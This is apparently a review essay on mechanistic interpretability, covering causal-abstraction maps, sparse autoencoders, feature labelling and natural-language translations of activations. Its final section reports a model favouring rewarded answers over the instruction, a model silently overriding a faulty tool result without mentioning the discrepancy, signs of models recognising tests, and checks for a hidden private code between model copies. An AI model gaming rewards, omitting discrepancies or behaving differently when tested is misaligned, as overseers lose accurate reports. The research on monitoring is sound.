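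Nobody would have proposed that rule, but the other task tested a plausible hypothesis. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, perhaps using a variable for whether to carry a 1. If so, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations had failed to find a variable with this effect, but a search using the slightly more flexible maps succeeded.

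Sutter, Yao and colleagues give several reasons to think that this variable was a parasite:

- In the plane that the map had found, sums with and without a carry were separated along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For the genuine rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb, the two directions could be made to coincide.
- Removing the plane from the activations left the model 98.8 per cent accurate, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Removing random planes left it 99.12 per cent accurate on average.
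- The same method could make the carry appear to change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy in each case.

The last result is the most persuasive, because carrying a 1 never changes a sum by 7. The second is weaker, both because a network can sometimes compensate for missing activations and because removing this plane did slightly more harm than removing a typical random one. These results don't rule out a carry variable, since Llama may encode one in a form that the maps could not find.

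Parasites also fail one of Woodward and Hitchcock's conditions, that an intervention on a variable may affect the output only through that variable. In the patch example, the intervention changes the shape activation but also, separately, the two activations that determine the output. Treating the whole combination as the network's shape variable doesn't solve the problem, because cutting a red octagon into a circle changes only the shape activation. The network still outputs "stop", whereas the model based on shape predicts "go". So editing the input can expose a parasite that an interchange intervention does not.

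### Do the maps hold for new inputs?

Geiger, Harding and Icard propose judging an algorithm by how well it predicts what a system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can say whether two pairs of faces and shapes are alike, and we explain this by saying that the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or applied only to faces and shapes.

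This test exposes some contrived maps. In the task with names, Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps worked on new sentences with names from the training data, but scored poorly on sentences with new names. The map behind the false account of the patch network has a similar weakness. It covers four pairs of activations but gives no basis for predicting the answers for a fifth. The account based on the sum predicts that a new shade with activations 0.7 and 0.5 will get "stop".

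There is also evidence that genuine causal variables are useful for prediction. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the model's activations realise the key variables of the algorithm on a given input. The other predicts from the values of those variables. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both predicted correctness better than methods that used features chosen without regard to their causal role. For example, one task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the unfamiliar inputs gave prices in Turkish lira.

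These results support the linear maps that Huang and colleagues used. But new inputs do not always expose a parasite. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make the topic of a review control its sentiment, so that reviews of films and other entertainment counted as positive and reviews of food as negative. On nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, changing the topic still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The new words did not expose the parasite because they differed from one another in topic just as the old ones had.

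New inputs expose a parasite only if they distinguish it from its rivals, as a single red circle would in the patch network. The range of inputs a map has to cover therefore matters. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) make this range explicit for causal models with random noise. They choose a set of conditions close to the observed ones and look for the map whose worst error across that set is smallest. They did not study neural networks, but an investigator could similarly state the range before fitting a map to one.

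### Which differences between maps matter?

An algorithm can match the same network through many different maps, and some of the differences between these maps are harmless. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider networks that represent each concept by a block of several numbers. They conclude that every match between blocks and concepts is guaranteed to survive if we transform the numbers within a block in any reversible way and move them to new positions, but not if we mix one block with another.

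Mixing can cause trouble even when it loses no information. Suppose one number records whether a patch is red and another whether it is light. We could replace the first with a number that records whether those two answers agree, and still work out whether the patch is red. But we could no longer change the answer to "not red" by setting one number to a fixed value, because the right value would depend on whether the patch was light.

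They also tested whether interventions carry over between networks that learned their blocks separately. They trained a reference network and ten others to compress and reconstruct artificial data, then kept the reference and the four others that reconstructed the data accurately. When they changed a concept in the reference network and transferred the change, the error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. This was a favourable test, because the networks' structure matched the process that generated the data.

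The theorem assumes that someone has already matched the blocks to the concepts correctly, so we cannot use it to choose the starting match. The false account of the patch network uses the concepts "light" and "scarlet or navy", and a shade is scarlet or navy exactly when it is both red and light or neither. If we start with "red" and "light", we can reach the false account only by mixing blocks, but if we start with "light" and "scarlet or navy", "red" is the concept that requires mixing.

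Other kinds of explanation have the same difficulty. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined two ways of explaining a network and found that neither gave a unique answer. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret it. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and search for it in the activations. Several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm matched different parts of it. They ask whether an explanation needs to be unique.

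The mapping need not be unique if the alternatives are compatible. "Red" and "exact shade" can both describe the patch network correctly at different levels of detail, and two maps that differ only within blocks lead to the same explanation. But the network cannot classify patches both by adding two activations and by comparing "light" with "scarlet or navy".

### From control to explanation

A successful interchange intervention shows that an experimenter can control the output by changing the activations. But when we say that the network output "stop" because the patch was red, we mean that the patch's redness led to the output when the network ran normally. To support this claim, an investigator needs evidence that did not come from fitting the map. The investigator can edit the picture to test whether the output responds to the concept, remove the chosen directions to test whether the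 output depends on them, and use inputs that separate the concept from its rivals to test whether the account still holds.

We also need to compare a score with what the same kind of map achieves for a random network or an absurd hypothesis. The carry variable in Llama looked convincing until the same kind of map could also make the carry add 7. If the absurd version works about as well as the plausible one, the score is no reason to include the plausible concept in the vocabulary.

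## What if the network's distinctions have no names, or several vocabularies fit?

Most of the tests so far begin with a concept someone has proposed. To find properties nobody has thought of, some researchers use an algorithm to extract a vocabulary from the activations and name its entries afterwards.

### Sparse dictionaries

The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations with a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its encoder and decoder as follows, where h is the list of activations, s the feature values and ĥ the rebuilt activations:

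s = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂s + b₂

The function σ prevents negative values and sets most features to 0. The decoder begins at a fixed point, b₂, and adds a direction for each active feature, multiplied by the feature's value. The features and their directions form a sparse dictionary. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(s),

where the first term is the squared distance between the real and the rebuilt activations, S is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ is the weight of that penalty.

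The patch network illustrates the trade-off. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature, "red", and rebuilds each shade as the average for its colour. Another has features for scarlet, crimson and navy, with the activations for sky as its fixed point, so it rebuilds every shade exactly. Let S be the number of active features.

| Dictionary | Average squared error | Average number of active features | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 0.2 |
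|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.034 | 0.50 | 0.084 | 0.134 |
| scarlet, crimson, navy | 0 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.150 |

The lower penalty favours the exact shade and the higher one favours "red". Proportionality was supposed to settle this choice, but here the choice depends on a number that the researcher picks. Neither term in the objective refers to the network's output.

A transcoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reads the activations entering one of the network's processing steps and predicts the activations leaving it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a sparse autoencoder's feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so following the feature through the layer means following all of them. With a transcoder, researchers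 can connect the features on one side of the step directly to those on the other.

### The unexplained remainder

A dictionary rarely rebuilds the activations exactly, and its features don't explain the difference, h − ĥ. Researchers can test whether this difference matters by running the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations, as Kůr and colleagues did to measure fidelity error.

The size of the remainder does not reliably show whether leaving it out changes the network's decision. The dictionary with only "red" rebuilds scarlet as (0.7, 0.65), which adds up to 1.35. With the same remainder left out, the patch network still outputs "stop", but the stricter network, which needs a sum above 1.4, does not.

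In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a large language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using its own neurons rather than a learned dictionary. Each time the model ran, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of its neuron activations to zero. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9 per cent, so the model needs only a small share of its activations to predict text almost as well as before. But because the loss is an average over a lot of text, the weak activations could still decide a particular output.

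The remainder of a sparse dictionary can also contain whole concepts. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. They added features one at a time from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some of the added features reduced the error, so they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked.

### No privileged size

A larger dictionary leaves out less, but it also divides information differently. When Leask and colleagues added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some increased the error because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information. The larger dictionary had often split a broad feature into narrower ones. In an earlier study they describe, a feature for base64-encoded text split into three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

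Leask and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries merge features as well as split them, so splitting does not end at a set of smallest features. If it did, it would be harmless. They imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe every input with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have one feature for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active. If both reconstruct the activations perfectly and the penalty counts active features, the loss is 2λ for the six-feature dictionary and λ for the nine-feature one. Training therefore favours the combinations even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

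They looked for such mergers in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary. It broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So a small dictionary is incomplete, while a large one contains features that can be broken into others. They conclude that choosing a size is subjective and advise researchers to try several for the task at hand. But the second autoencoder also has a size and a penalty that someone must choose, so there is no more reason to treat "scientist" as a final unit than "Einstein".

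Even given these experiments, some dictionaries can explain a given decision better than others. If a network outputs "stop" for anything red, "red square" is too specific, and the nine-feature dictionary can express "red" only by listing three features. Interchange interventions on colour alone could also provide evidence for describing the network with separate variables for colour and shape, which the sparsity penalty does not. Barez and colleagues list another weakness of sparse autoencoders, that their features can change when training starts from different random numbers.

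Some researchers have returned to neurons, whose number is fixed by the network. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes training versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger versions separate neurons responded to particular cars. This is also splitting, but it happens in the networks themselves, since the larger ones compute with finer distinctions.

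Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate depends on what counts as one job, for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages are the same thing, so people describing neurons also have to choose the right level of detail. A concept doesn't have to correspond to a single neuron, as in the rotated network for "p and q".

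### Naming the features

An extracted feature has a direction and a value but no name. To label it, researchers usually collect the inputs on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions, which they then scored by several methods:

- Detection: a language model reads the description and predicts whether the neuron will be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
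- Simulation: the language model predicts the neuron's activation for each word. When they switched the neuron off and put the predicted strong activations in its place, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- Writing inputs: the language model writes text that fits the description. The neuron was more active on this text than on anything in a collection of 10 billion word pieces.

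A label that is too broad can easily pass a detection test against random examples. Suppose a feature is active only for scarlet and someone labels it "red". We test the label on 100 pictures of scarlet patches and 100 random pictures, five of which show crimson. The label is wrong only about the crimson ones, so it is 97.5 per cent accurate. If the second hundred were all crimson, its accuracy would be 50 per cent. To find out whether a label is narrow enough, we have to test it on near misses like these.

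People read a feature's label rather than its direction, so an explanation is imprecise if the label is. The stricter network outputs "stop" only for scarlet. An experimenter could find the scarlet feature and confirm by intervention that the output depends on it, but then report that the network output "stop" because the patch was red. Every measurement would be correct, but the explanation would wrongly imply that the network also outputs "stop" for crimson.

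A label can also miss what a neuron does if it describes only the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons in a Llama model add to its output as well as what activates them. One neuron adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for John, the Gospel writer. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John, so it would do little to explain why the model answered "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, so neurons whose inputs seem unrelated may be easier to name from their effects.

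Good names for the features would still leave the connections between them to be interpreted. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even in a perfect set of features, two can be strongly connected although they are never active together. Someone reading that connection would then see a causal role that it doesn't play in the network's ordinary behaviour.

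### New words for machine concepts

Sometimes no label is tight because no existing word fits. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in 2025 that people need new words for machine concepts. If English had no word for "light", we could invent one for what scarlet and sky share, and teach it by showing examples of both.

A new word makes a property easier to mention, but people also have to be able to apply it. We can test this by teaching the word with some inputs and asking people to sort others. If their answers match the feature's activity, including on near misses, they have learned a concept they can use in explanations. If they can only memorise the examples, the word just labels those examples. Franklin-Hall's objection still applies, because coining a word for "red patch, dot pattern or brick wall" would not improve the explanation.

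Nobody yet knows whether people can learn enough such words. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) state as a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. They think research into the mechanisms of networks would be hopeless if this were false. But the conjecture could be true of some decisions and false of others.

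### Valid explanations and good ones

If several vocabularies fit a network, we need a reason besides fit to prefer one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) separate the conditions that make an explanation valid from the virtues that make it good. A valid explanation of a network's mechanism has to be about the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make testable predictions. The full computational trace, a record of every activation and arithmetic step, meets all of these conditions. But it is a bad explanation because, as Millière and Buckner argued, nobody could tell from it which steps mattered.

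Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their explanatory virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science and give each a formula. An explanation's accuracy is the probability it assigns to the data used to construct it, and its fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to new data. For the patch network, a table of the four shades and their outputs is as accurate as the rule "red gets 'stop'", but less fruitful because it doesn't cover a fifth shade.

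Simplicity is harder to define and can be measured in several ways. One measure is the number of things an explanation mentions, another is the number of bits needed to state it, and a third is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. "Red" is one concept, while the table lists four shades, but fully defining which mixtures of light count as red might take more bits than specifying the four shades.

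They also value explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity.

This helps with lists. Suppose it takes 10 bits to add "or a brick wall" to the rule about red. Without this entry, the rule treats the output for each brick wall as a coin toss, so recording the output takes 1 bit per picture. The entry then improves the explanation only if the data contain more than ten brick walls, and an entry that covers one odd picture makes it worse. But if brick walls are common in the data and the network always outputs "stop" for them, the longer list scores better, however little its entries have in common.

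Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such virtues signs of truth. That makes sense when a scientist has to guess at a hidden mechanism, but the case for simplicity is different when we already have every weight. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat explanation as a problem of communication instead. They divide the length of a full description of the network's behaviour into two parts:

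L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation).

The first part is the explanation's complexity. The second is the amount of correction its mistakes need, so less correction means higher faithfulness. The full trace needs no corrections but is extremely long. "The network is a mathematical function" is very short, but the corrections must supply all the detail. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on the errors and look for the simplest explanation within it, rather than minimising the sum of the two parts. They also require the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each part of the network that it covers.

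The result depends on the choice of inputs and the choice of language. On data set B, "octagon" is as short as "red" and also needs no corrections. Gauderis and colleagues note that measuring the errors under interventions would make the explanation causally faithful. If the language has no word for a property, we have to spell the property out every time. If that takes 50 bits, and a new word takes 50 bits to define and 5 to use, the word saves space from its second use. Description length therefore gives one measure of when a new word is worth learning.

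A shorter explanation is not necessarily easier to understand, though. In their *Mathematical Philosophy* paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that explanations compress what they explain, but note that a zip file is also compressed and is no easier to understand than the original.

### When are two explanations the same?

Some explanations that seem to compete may be the same explanation in different words. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, "it adds two activations" and "it compares 'light' with 'scarlet or navy'" are different explanations of the patch network, because someone could build a network that does only one of these.

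Nobody can examine every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use a test that compares two existing ones. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a variant's activations are more like those of another variant of the same network or like those of the other network, where "like" means that a linear map can turn one set into the other. Each of n rounds has two such comparisons. If the variant's own network is closer in s of them, the score is

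1 − |s/n − 1|.

When the networks are indistinguishable, the variant's own network is closer about half the time, so s is about n and the score is close to 1. When that network is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

They checked the test on six hand-built networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. Variants of the same network scored high. Different sorting networks scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the counting networks. The intermediate score doesn't settle whether sorting upwards and sorting downwards are the same explanation, which depends on the level of detail.

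Researchers could use the test to apply an explanation of a small network to a larger one, but the test does not produce an explanation itself. It depends on the restriction to linear maps, because with unrestricted maps, almost all algorithms for the same task would be equivalent under Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

### Translating activations into text

These difficulties have affected what researchers try to do. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A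 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older aim on the grounds that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it easier to work out what is going on.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate activations into words. One copy of a language model receives an activation vector, the list of activations at one position in a text, and writes a few paragraphs about it. A second copy reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. The method has the structure of a sparse autoencoder, but ordinary language replaces the list of features, so the vocabulary is no longer a fixed set of entries.

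Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the second copy always outputs the average vector and 1 if its reconstructions are always exact. Explanations for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The score was already 0.3 to 0.4 before the training on reconstruction, when the first copy had learned only to imitate summaries of the preceding text. A good part of the final score may therefore reflect what the text was about, and the score doesn't show which of this information the model went on to use.

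The maps are also extremely flexible, since each is a language model. By contrast, the Jacobian lens, another tool for reading out concepts, uses one linear map per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved the lens in *Circuits Updates*, 2026). Because the maps are so flexible, the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the translations, reordering their points and putting them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

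That meaning is often partly false. A translation for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not include. During training, reconstruction improved but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred at several positions. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false. The reconstruction score therefore applies to the translation as a whole and does not show whether any one sentence is true, whereas an explanation of a decision usually rests on one or two sentences.

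We can test a single sentence of a translation by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the translation of the model's activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt the vector from both versions, and added the difference to the activations. With a strong enough change, the couplet ended with a word such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids that problem. The model was asked for an odd number in a setting that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, the model gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change to its activations.

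As with the parasite features, a stricter comparison than a random change would be to edit the translation to state an absurd rule and see whether the output followed that too.

Translations sometimes suggest that a model regards its situation as a test, although it has not written this. Such claims can't be checked against the model's text or by direct observation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied the inputs. The claims were more common for real tests than for ordinary use, and rarer when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This supports the claims as a group, but it does not establish that a suspicion of being tested influenced any particular answer.

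They recommend using translations to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one case, a faulty tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate analysis estimated how features affected the output. It found that a feature for "ends with 91" was active on the original problem, and that the final answer depended more on this earlier result than on the tool's. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring of deployed models on translation tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.
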